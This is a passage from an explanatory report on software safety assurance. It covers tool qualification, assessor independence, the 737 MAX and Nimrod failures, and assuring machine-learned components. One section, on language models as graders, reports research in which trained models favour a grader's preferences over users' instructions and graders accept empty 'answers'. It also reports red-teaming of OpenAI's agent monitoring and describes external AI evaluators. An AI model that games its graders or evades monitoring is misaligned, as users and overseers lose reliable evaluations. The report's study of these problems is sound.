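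Assessors could also ask certifiers, the people who approve software, for estimates. Rushby and colleagues propose having them imagine 100 systems that met a particular group of DO-178C objectives, such as the seven concerning the detailed requirements, and estimate how many might ever fail because of a mistake in those requirements. Researchers could compare the estimates with the number of real systems that met the same objectives and have operated without such a failure. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses. Certifiers may be guessing, and years without a failure do not prove that none will come. In 2025 Salako and Muhammad still considered it an open question how best to turn varied evidence into even a partial prior.

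How much this matters depends on the target. If two assessors of the shutdown function disagree about whether θ is 0.9 or 0.01, they can resolve this by running 9,186 tests instead of 2,397, which takes less than a week at one test a minute. Testing offers no such remedy for a flight control program with a target of one failure in a billion hours, because 10,000 hours without a failure would raise a guaranteed confidence of 90% only to 90.0001%.

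## Whether the tools, verifiers and assessors can be trusted

Calculations that combine prior confidence with test results depend on accurate results. But software usually records the results and people interpret them, and both can be wrong.

### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

A compiler turns source code into the instructions a computer runs, so a mistake in the compiler can introduce a fault into a program whose source code is correct. A static analyser only examines the code, so it cannot introduce a fault, but it can miss one.

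Tool qualification means showing that a tool can be trusted for the work it replaces. Rushby explains that DO-178B made this very demanding for tools that could insert an error and much easier for tools that could only miss one. Developers usually leave their compilers unqualified, which is one reason they must test the executable code so extensively.

DO-178C added a class for checking tools whose results developers use to justify skipping other work. Suppose an analyser proves that a program never divides by zero. It is an ordinary checking tool if the proof only replaces a manual review for that mistake, but it needs stricter qualification if the developers also drop some of their tests because of the proof.

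DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| DAL of the software | Tool that could insert an error | Checking tool that justifies omitting other work | Other checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

IEC 61508 sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, neither generate code nor check it. T2 tools check the software and can miss a fault, while T3 tools help generate the code and can introduce one. Developers must assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those tools might fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification.

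ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, treats tools that could introduce errors the same way as tools that could fail to detect them. In either case, developers assess how likely they are to prevent or notice the tool's mistakes. High confidence that they would do so gives the tool a tool confidence level (TCL) of 1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence means TCL2, and anything lower means TCL3.

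### A coverage tool that reports too much

Suppose the shutdown function's program has 400 branches. The developers' tests run 396 of them, but a bug in the coverage tool makes it report that they ran all 400. One of the four untested branches restarts the program after a brief power cut.

Each test result is still correct, but the developers now wrongly believe they have run every branch. An accurate report would have led them to ask why no test reached the restart code. They might have found a missing test, a missing requirement about power cuts, or code that should have been removed.

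The effect on the claimed pfd depends on the rest of the argument. If the testers ran 4,603 random emergencies without a failure, those still support a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence, because the zero-failure formula does not use coverage. But suppose the assessor was 90% confident that the program was perfect, partly because of the coverage report, and therefore accepted 2,397 tests. If the assessor learns about the bug and lowers that prior confidence to 50%, the guaranteed confidence in the pfd falls from 99% to

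0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/11) ≈ 92%.

Getting back to 99% would take about 2,200 more tests.

The bug is also systematic, so if the company used the same tool on a backup system written by a different team, that system may have untested branches of the same kind.

DO-330 puts an ordinary coverage tool at its lowest qualification level, even for Level A software, because a missed branch does no harm unless it also contains a fault. ISO 26262 could require the strictest treatment for the same tool if nobody was likely to notice its mistake. Whether anyone would notice seems the better question here, since developers rarely measure coverage a second time. They could easily check the tool by removing the only test that reaches a certain branch and seeing whether the reported coverage falls.

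### Independence and competence

IEC 61508 has three grades of independence for safety assessors: an independent person, department or organisation. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice depends on how new and complex the design is and how much experience the developers have with similar ones. ISO 26262 has a similar scale, and its top grade requires independence in management, resources and the authority to release the product. DO-178C requires only someone other than the developer, and a tool can take that person's place.

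These grades describe who works for whom, but they don't ensure that the assessor thinks differently from the developers. An assessor from another organisation who starts from the developers' list of hazards can easily overlook any hazard the developers missed.

To show competence, assessors usually present their qualifications, training and experience with similar systems. This is process evidence about the assessor, and it leaves the usual inductive gap. A more direct test would be to plant known mistakes in a safety argument and count how many the assessor finds.

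Competent people can also disagree widely. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), Lauridsen and colleagues compared seven teams' risk analyses of the same ammonia store. The teams gave very different estimates of how often the same accidents would happen, but largely agreed on which would be the most serious. If software assessors are similar, their judgement is more useful for finding dangers than for estimating their probability.

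### Company employees who act for the regulator

According to Rushby, European authorities charge companies for oversight, whereas the FAA does not and relies on designated engineering representatives, who work for the companies they check.

The main argument for the practice is that the representatives know the product better. An engineer who has spent years on a fuel system knows which parts caused trouble and whom to ask about them. Rushby notes that when companies outsource software, the representatives are often external consultants. These consultants may have fewer ties to the developers, but they may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down.

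The conflict of interest can be serious because a company may lose a lot of money if one of its own engineers withholds approval. A US House committee examined this conflict in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after the two crashes. By then the FAA had authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing managed the employees who acted for the regulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests.

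The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, so using only government staff would not have removed the pressure. In December 2020, Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA more control over who represents it at large manufacturers, and prohibited the manufacturers' managers from interfering with those representatives.

### Language models as graders

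Developers now hand some checking to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A language model can look for mistakes in code or grade another model's answers against written criteria. Under aviation's definitions, it is an ordinary checking tool if people still do all their other checks, and it belongs in the stricter class if people use its results to justify skipping some of them.

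A grader used in training can also insert errors, which makes it more like a compiler than a coverage tool. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, often using another model to assign the scores. If the grader rewards answers that merely sound right, the trained model learns to produce them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which showed that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as such training continues.

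Researchers have measured several kinds of grader error:

- **Wrong verdicts.** For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues had AI models reproduce research papers and compared automated grades with those of human experts. The best grader had an F1 score, a combined measure of false passes and missed passes, of 0.83 out of 1. That is roughly one wrong verdict in six.
- **Empty answers.** In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao, Haolin Liu and colleagues submitted "answers" that consisted only of a colon or a phrase announcing that reasoning would follow. Some graders accepted certain of these more than half the time.
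- **Sensitivity to order.** Jiang, Chen and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two programs in *CodeJudgeBench* (2025). Swapping the order of the programs could substantially change how often the models chose correctly.

Ordinary automated tests are sometimes wrong too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written code changes for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. They also approved only about two-thirds of the human-written changes that projects had accepted, so their judgments were also unreliable, and METR adjusted its estimate for this.

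The graders from 2025 are far behind today's best models, so their error rates don't necessarily apply to current graders. Developers need to measure the error rate of the grader they use, on the kind of material it will grade.

A grader's average error rate can be misleading. Suppose a grader examines 4,603 randomly chosen answers and finds nothing unacceptable. If it detects 83% of unacceptable answers of every kind, the result supports a failure rate of at most 0.0012 at 99% confidence, rather than the 0.001 it would support if the grader detected them all. But if the grader never recognises one kind, such as a false statement with a convincing citation, grading more answers will never establish an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

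A monitor also misses anything that developers do not connect it to. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to these runs for its most capable models.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies used to control most of what outsiders saw and published. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model and including their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

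Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company developing it before release, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs. Evaluators therefore need process evidence, most of which is inside the company.

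In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms differ considerably, as the table shows for METR at Anthropic and two of OpenAI's assessors. The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

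| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations and records of earlier runs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
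| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees say | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. At OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work but welcomes the programme as a whole.

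Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, and will publish what OpenAI granted and refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx values these conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

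Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These restrictions can keep mistaken rumours out of a report, but they also give OpenAI some control over evidence that only its employees can provide.

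Redactions can remove much of the evidence even when the company has no veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they must trust METR about much of the missing evidence.

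METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both organisations had seen extensive internal data, so access alone did not settle whether the models had crossed it. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

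Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers this sort of independence inadequate. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

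Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges raised this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but the right to publish does not resolve it. METR's staff are not on Anthropic's payroll, but they have no regulator's authority to stop a model's release. By contrast, a designated engineering representative can withhold an approval on the FAA's behalf, even while on the payroll of the company seeking it.

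## Standards compliance mistaken for demonstrated safety

An engineer who approves an aircraft system on the FAA's behalf finds that it complies with the regulations. Airlines and passengers understand the approval to mean that the aircraft is safe. They are usually right, but inferring safety from compliance requires further reasons.

### The missing premises

The argument "this system meets the standard, so it is safe" needs three more premises:

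- The standard fits the system, including its particular dangers and the place where people will use it.
- The requirements are the right ones, so a system that meets them will be safe.
- The compliance is real, meaning that competent people did the required work properly on the version now in use.

Compliance is the easiest of the three premises to audit, because the work leaves records. Suppose an assessor of the shutdown function is 90% sure of each premise and the doubts are independent. The argument then supports safety with only 0.9³ ≈ 73% confidence. A perfect audit would remove all doubt about compliance but raise that confidence only to 81%. Raising it further requires examining the requirements and whether the standard fits the function.

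### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

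In October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

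Lowering the nose would normally reduce the measured angle and stop MCAS, but the faulty sensor kept reading high whatever the aircraft did. The FAA (2020) identified two further flaws. The pilots' trim corrections reset MCAS so that it could act again, and each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved.

According to Daniels and Tudor, the software implemented its requirements correctly. Testing the code more thoroughly against those requirements would not have exposed the danger.

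#### A difference of a few seconds

Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake and rated this failure condition as major, which made MCAS Level C software. *Correctness by Construction* (Ladkin, 2020) quotes an explanation of the rating from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020). Boeing assumed that the average pilot would react within four seconds, which made the event hazardous. If a pilot took more than ten seconds, the event would be catastrophic. Boeing then lowered the rating from hazardous to major because a typical flight was unlikely to be outside normal flight conditions.

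The rating affected whether one sensor was enough. Ladkin cites an estimate that such sensors last about 90,000 operating hours on the Boeing 747, which gives a failure rate of

1 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

If the MAX's sensors were similar and every failure triggered MCAS, this failure rate would roughly match the tolerable rate for a major failure condition but be about a hundred times too high for a hazardous one. For a catastrophic condition, the rules would have prohibited relying on a single sensor, however reliable. A stricter rating could therefore have prevented the accidents by forcing Boeing to change the design.

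The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about how 737 MAX pilots would respond were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing had also tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

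The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A safety argument that depends on a quick diagnosis still needs evidence that ordinary crews can make it while several alarms are sounding.

Boeing also changed the design during certification, extending MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and increasing its maximum command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots repeated the simulator assessment, and Boeing kept the same rating. The process did not require Boeing to submit the documents describing the wider range, so it did not give them to FAA certification engineers. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that in 2012 Boeing had mentioned MCAS in only two lines of a 482-slide presentation.

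#### Was the MAX compliant?

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's majority staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing models.

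Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system in the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). In a letter introducing JATR's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), its chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that complying with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". Complex systems can interact in ways that the people who wrote the regulations did not foresee.

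One such gap was in the rule for modified aircraft, which required Boeing to reassess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. Some of the regulations that applied to the MAX dated from 1967. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the modified-aircraft rule, but that it did not require them to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. The inspector general recommended updating the rule and still lists the recommendation as open.

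There are also doubts about whether the MAX complied. JATR found the documents on MCAS so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020) argues that MCAS violated two of Boeing's own requirements, which said that it must not interfere with recovery from a dive or interact with the piloting in an objectionable way. Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, is not a neutral source, but what happened on the two flights is hard to reconcile with these requirements. An aircraft can violate general requirements even when its program follows the detailed ones.

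Boeing intended the MAX's alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors to be standard, but the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

The crashes therefore show that the FAA could accept an unsafe aircraft as compliant, but not that an aircraft that actually met every requirement, including Boeing's own, would have crashed.

### Warsaw and São Paulo

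The A320's software at Warsaw in 1993 also followed an unsafe requirement. Unlike MCAS, which acted when it should not have, it delayed reverse thrust and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help an aircraft slow down) when the pilots needed them.

The designers had good reason to restrict reverse thrust, since using it in flight can cause a crash. But the restriction made landing in wet, windy conditions more dangerous.

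Daniels and Tudor describe a similar accident at São Paulo in 2007. One of an A320's thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot moved only the other engine's lever to reverse. The requirements allowed the software to deploy equipment for slowing the aircraft only when both levers were at idle or reverse. The aircraft overran the runway. The software had again done what its requirements specified, but its designers had not handled this situation safely.

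### Nimrod XV230

An explicit safety case should make such mistakes easier to find, because developers have to explain why their requirements are enough. But people can also produce a safety case just to satisfy a rule that requires one.

In September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. An independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

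Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became largely a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead as if the work were essentially complete.

The safety case was supposed to test whether the aircraft was safe, but its authors assumed from the start that it was. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) consider this kind of confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases. They also found little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort, though they note that this is true of most safety activities. Replacing a process standard with a requirement to write a safety case may therefore only change which document people mistake for evidence of safety.

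### Certified devices in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants increasingly buy ordinary industrial devices that contain software, such as temperature sensors and power supplies. They buy so few that manufacturers have little reason to reveal how the devices work, which makes a certificate of compliance with IEC 61508 attractive. In *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, Guerra and Hinde examine what a buyer can learn from such a certificate. Both work for Adelard, a British consultancy that assesses these devices.

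| Usually in the certificate and its supporting reports | Usually missing |
|---|---|
| The device's name and version | Whether the device suits the buyer's plant |
| The standard and the level achieved | How confident the assessors were in that level |
| A summary of what the assessors did | Details of the development process and the manufacturer's tests |
| The assessors' conclusions | How the assessors reached them |

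Whether a device is suitable can depend on how it fails. Suppose a certified pressure sensor gives a low reading whenever it detects an internal fault. The assessors may count this as a safe failure, and it would be safe in a system that shuts down when pressure is low. But in a system that shuts down when pressure is high, two such failures among its three sensors could prevent a shutdown. The certificate is valid, but it is based on a different use.

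Certificates also take little account of complexity. IEC 61508 does not adjust its verification techniques to the length of the program, although a longer program will usually contain more faults. Guerra and Hinde use a mathematical result to show why this matters. Suppose a program starts with N faults, and developers remove each one when it first causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λT) of going unnoticed for T hours. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is therefore

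λe^(−λT).

This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). All N faults together can contribute at most N/(eT), so the mean time between failures is at least

eT ÷ N.

After 10,000 hours of operation, a program that started with one fault has a guaranteed mean of at least about 27,000 hours between failures. For a program 50 times as long that started with 50 faults, the same 10,000 hours guarantee a mean of only about 540 hours. The longer program may do much better than this. Devices running the two programs could have the same certificate even though their guarantees differ by a factor of 50.

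Uncertainty can also lower the safety integrity level (SIL) a buyer should rely on. In one experiment, experts reviewed evidence that systems had reached SIL 2, stated how confident they were in it, and decided to treat the systems as SIL 1 because of their doubts. IEC 61508 requires at least 70% confidence in hardware failure rates but has no such rule for the SIL of software.

Guerra and Hinde report finding significant weaknesses in the development process of a system certified to SIL 3. They also quote the manufacturer Rosemount, which called Adelard's assessment one of the most rigorous it had experienced, and say that makers of certified devices often respond this way, though Adelard sells such assessments. The SIL 3 example shows that a buyer cannot assume certifiers have found every serious problem, but it doesn't show how often they miss one.

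One solution is to keep the certificate but also examine the device's behaviour and weaknesses directly. The results of each can guide the other. If an assessor finds that the manufacturer reviewed its fault-detection code poorly, for example, engineers can concentrate their tests on that code.

### What compliance is good for

Rushby says standards set a "floor", so that systems built to them are very likely to be safe enough. According to Hart's letter, airliners had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. That record cannot show that a particular design is safe, but it is a good reason to keep the standards and add what they leave out.

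Compliance also makes audits possible. Experts may disagree for months about whether a safety argument is convincing, but an inspector can quickly check whether a company kept a required record. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had come from a repair company in Florida. In October 2019, the FAA revoked the company's certificate, partly because it had failed to complete and keep required records since 2009. The record-keeping rule gave the FAA clear grounds to act, though the agency did so only after the crash.

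Finally, standards help establish who is responsible. The certification process already called for safety assessments, so JATR could identify those that Boeing had not consistently updated when MCAS changed. Without agreed duties, each organisation can more easily claim that another was responsible for a missing check.

### Questions to ask about a compliance claim

An assessor can find out whether people are using compliance in place of a safety argument by asking:

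- Why is meeting this requirement enough to prevent harm? For the shutdown function, the answer is the calculation that the pressure will stay below 200 bar. "The standard requires it" is not an answer.
- Which assumption would change the conclusion if it were wrong, and who has tested it? On the MAX, one such assumption was that pilots would react within four seconds.
- What has changed since the assessment? The answer should cover the device's use and surroundings as well as its software.
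- What result would have led the assessors to reject the system? If they cannot name one, they may have assumed that it was safe from the start, as happened with the Nimrod.
- What evidence would remain without the certificate? The shutdown function would still have its failure-free tests, the proof of its code and the measurements from the plant.

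## Machine-learned components in vehicles and aircraft

The shutdown function would have a proof of its code even without its certificate. A pedestrian detector, the part of a driverless car that finds people in camera images, has no such proof, because nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian. Its developers collect images in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training program then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, in a neural network until the network's output closely matches the marks. The developers choose the images and the training method, but they do not specify how the detector tells a person from a lamp post.

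### What the usual evidence loses

An engineer who reviews the shutdown function can find the number 150 in its code and trace it to a requirement about pressure. Nobody can trace the detector's weights to a requirement in this way, and a reviewer could read every weight and still not know whether the detector recognises a child behind a parked car. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret such weights, which limits how far they can link requirements to the implementation.

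Structural coverage, which can reveal missing tests in an ordinary program, is also meaningless for a neural network. Every image exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A photograph of an empty road would give full coverage without testing whether the network can detect a pedestrian.

The usual assurance methods still work for the ordinary code that reads the camera and runs the network. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) leaves faults in that code to existing standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. These standards help much less when the network runs as intended but fails to detect a person. Burton calls this kind of weakness an insufficiency. ISO 21448, another road vehicle standard, covers such weaknesses and requires developers to set numerical criteria for acceptable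 safety.

### What developers provide instead

Developers first need a requirement they can test. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague, so Burton would have them specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the detector must find them, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many images in a row it may get wrong. The requirement then takes the form of a contract. Whenever an image meets certain assumptions, such as a clean camera lens, the output must meet certain guarantees. Since nobody can check every possible image, the aim is

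P(guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion.

Five kinds of work help to support this claim.

| Work | Example for the detector | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements and checks | Enough correctly marked images of wheelchair users, at night and in rain | Process | The detector had the chance to learn these cases |
| Control of training | Records of the images, settings and software behind each version | Process | Engineers know how the delivered version came about and can trace the cause of a problem |
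| Performance on held-out data | The share of pedestrians missed in images kept out of training | Product | An estimate of the failure rate in the conditions those images represent |
| Robustness tests | The same images with added glare or noise | Product | Small changes do not make the detector fail |
| Monitoring in use | Alerts about unfamiliar images and records of missed pedestrians | Product | The assumptions still hold on the road |

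EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning requires developers to specify, among other things, the accuracy of the data, where it came from, how people labelled it and how well it represents the conditions of use. Developers also need separate datasets for training the network, comparing versions during development and running the final test.

Checks on the training images are process evidence about the detector, while checks on the test images are backing evidence. If the people who marked the test images overlooked the same half-hidden pedestrians that the detector misses, the detector would get a perfect score on images in which it had failed.

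Held-out images can support a claimed failure rate through the zero-failure formula only if the images are independent. At 30 images a second, 4,603 consecutive images cover about two and a half minutes and may show the same few people. Developers should therefore count separate encounters with pedestrians instead of images.

They also need to know how the errors are distributed. Suppose the car is in danger of hitting a pedestrian only if the detector misses that person in five images in a row, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But suppose the detector also never recognises one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual costume. The miss rate per image hardly changes, but the chance of five misses in a row rises about a hundredfold, to about one in 1,000.

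Robustness testers add noise to each test image or change its brightness, and measure how large the change must be before the detector fails. The results provide little evidence of how the detector will perform on images unlike any in the test set.

EASA expects the system to monitor its inputs and detect any from outside the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions for which the developers designed the component. This can be fairly simple if the input is a few numbers, but it is much harder with images, because a new kind of scene may not differ from familiar ones in any easily measured way.

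### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton connects these kinds of evidence by tracing a failure back to its cause. Suppose the training data contained few night-time images, so the detector is poor at recognising people in dark clothing. This insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as someone in a black coat stepping onto an unlit road. The detector then misses the person, but the car can still avoid an accident if another part of the system, such as a radar check, compensates for the error.

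Burton sorts the evidence by where it bears on this chain:

- **Direct measurement of the failure rate.** Developers test the whole system on a representative sample of situations.
- **Evaluation of insufficiencies.** They look for particular weaknesses, for example by testing people in dark clothing separately.
- **Measures during operation.** They show what proportion of the detector's errors the radar and other checks catch.
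- **Measures during design.** They improve the training data or change the network to remove the causes of errors.

The proportion of errors caught needs a separate estimate for each type of error. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Half of the misses are due to darkness, and the radar check catches 99% of those. The other half involve people standing next to metal barriers, and the check catches only 50% of them. The chance that the system misses a pedestrian is then

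0.0005 × 0.01 + 0.0005 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00026.

Nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the barriers, so better night-time performance would hardly help.

Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector includes measures for both false alarms and misses. A plausibility check can remove many false alarms, such as a "pedestrian" who appears in only one image. Misses are harder to catch afterwards, and there may be no effective check for some. Developers may therefore prefer a network that misses fewer people even if it raises more false alarms.

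The design measures are mainly process evidence, and Burton expects developers to confirm their effect with the first two categories. Developers can expect fewer misses at night after adding night-time images, but they have to test to find out how many remain. Burton thinks one category alone will usually not be enough. Even all the categories together leave what Burton calls a "leap of faith" from the measurements to the claim, and the framework has no formula for its size. The measured failure rate is also approximate, because nobody knows exactly how often each triggering condition occurs on the road.

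### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

A group including Xingyu Zhao, who helped adapt CBI to driverless cars, has developed a reliability model that accounts for how often conditions occur. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an extended version, which estimates the probability that a component misclassifies an input chosen at random from its operational profile.

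The assessor divides the possible inputs into small regions within which the right answer should stay the same. Slightly different versions of one photograph of a pedestrian should all count as a pedestrian, for example. By testing many such versions, the assessor estimates the chance f of a wrong answer in that region. The operational profile supplies w, the share of real inputs that fall in the region. The overall probability of misclassification is the weighted sum

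w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The table works through an invented example with four broad conditions instead of a huge number of small regions.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians in use | Chance of a miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, fully visible | 70% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Daylight, partly hidden | 15% | 0.002 | 0.00030 |
| Night, lit street | 12% | 0.001 | 0.00012 |
| Night, unlit road | 3% | 0.02 | 0.00060 |
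| **Total** | 100% | | **0.00109** |

A simple average of the four miss rates would give 0.0058, more than five times too high, because it counts unlit roads as a quarter of all driving. The weighting also shows which improvements would reduce the total more. Halving the miss rate on unlit roads would cut it by 28%, while removing every miss of a fully visible pedestrian in daylight would cut it by only 6%.

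Suppose a taxi company uses the same detector mostly at night, so that the shares become 35%, 10%, 40% and 15%. The total rises to 0.0036, more than three times the previous total.

The result can only be as accurate as the two sets of estimates. Images have too many possible pixel values for anyone to examine every region, and Dong and colleagues extended their earlier model partly to make it practical for larger problems. An overlooked region may have a much higher miss rate than its neighbours. The model gives a probability per input, so an assessor still has to work out how often several misses will occur in a row.

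### Methods and standards

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021, is a method for building a safety argument during development. Its six stages cover the argument's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The argument uses both process and product evidence, and at each stage developers explain why their evidence is sufficient. For the detector, they would first derive a safety requirement from the danger of hitting someone at a crossing, then use that requirement to justify their choice of images. The developers must not see the verification images, because they might tune the detector to them.

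In aviation, EASA calls its approach learning assurance. It covers all planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and generalizes to new data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds steps for data and training, which turns the V into a W. Developers must send requirements that emerge during training back to the safety engineers, much as they do with derived requirements under DO-178C.

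EASA will not at first accept machine-learned components at Levels A or B, because there is little operating experience and some objectives have no established means of compliance. Researchers are still working on means of compliance. An EASA project called MLEAP looked for practical ways to show that data is representative and that models are robust and generalise to new inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes how developers should achieve EASA's objectives as an open question, because the agency does not specify the tools and processes. The paper proposes some.

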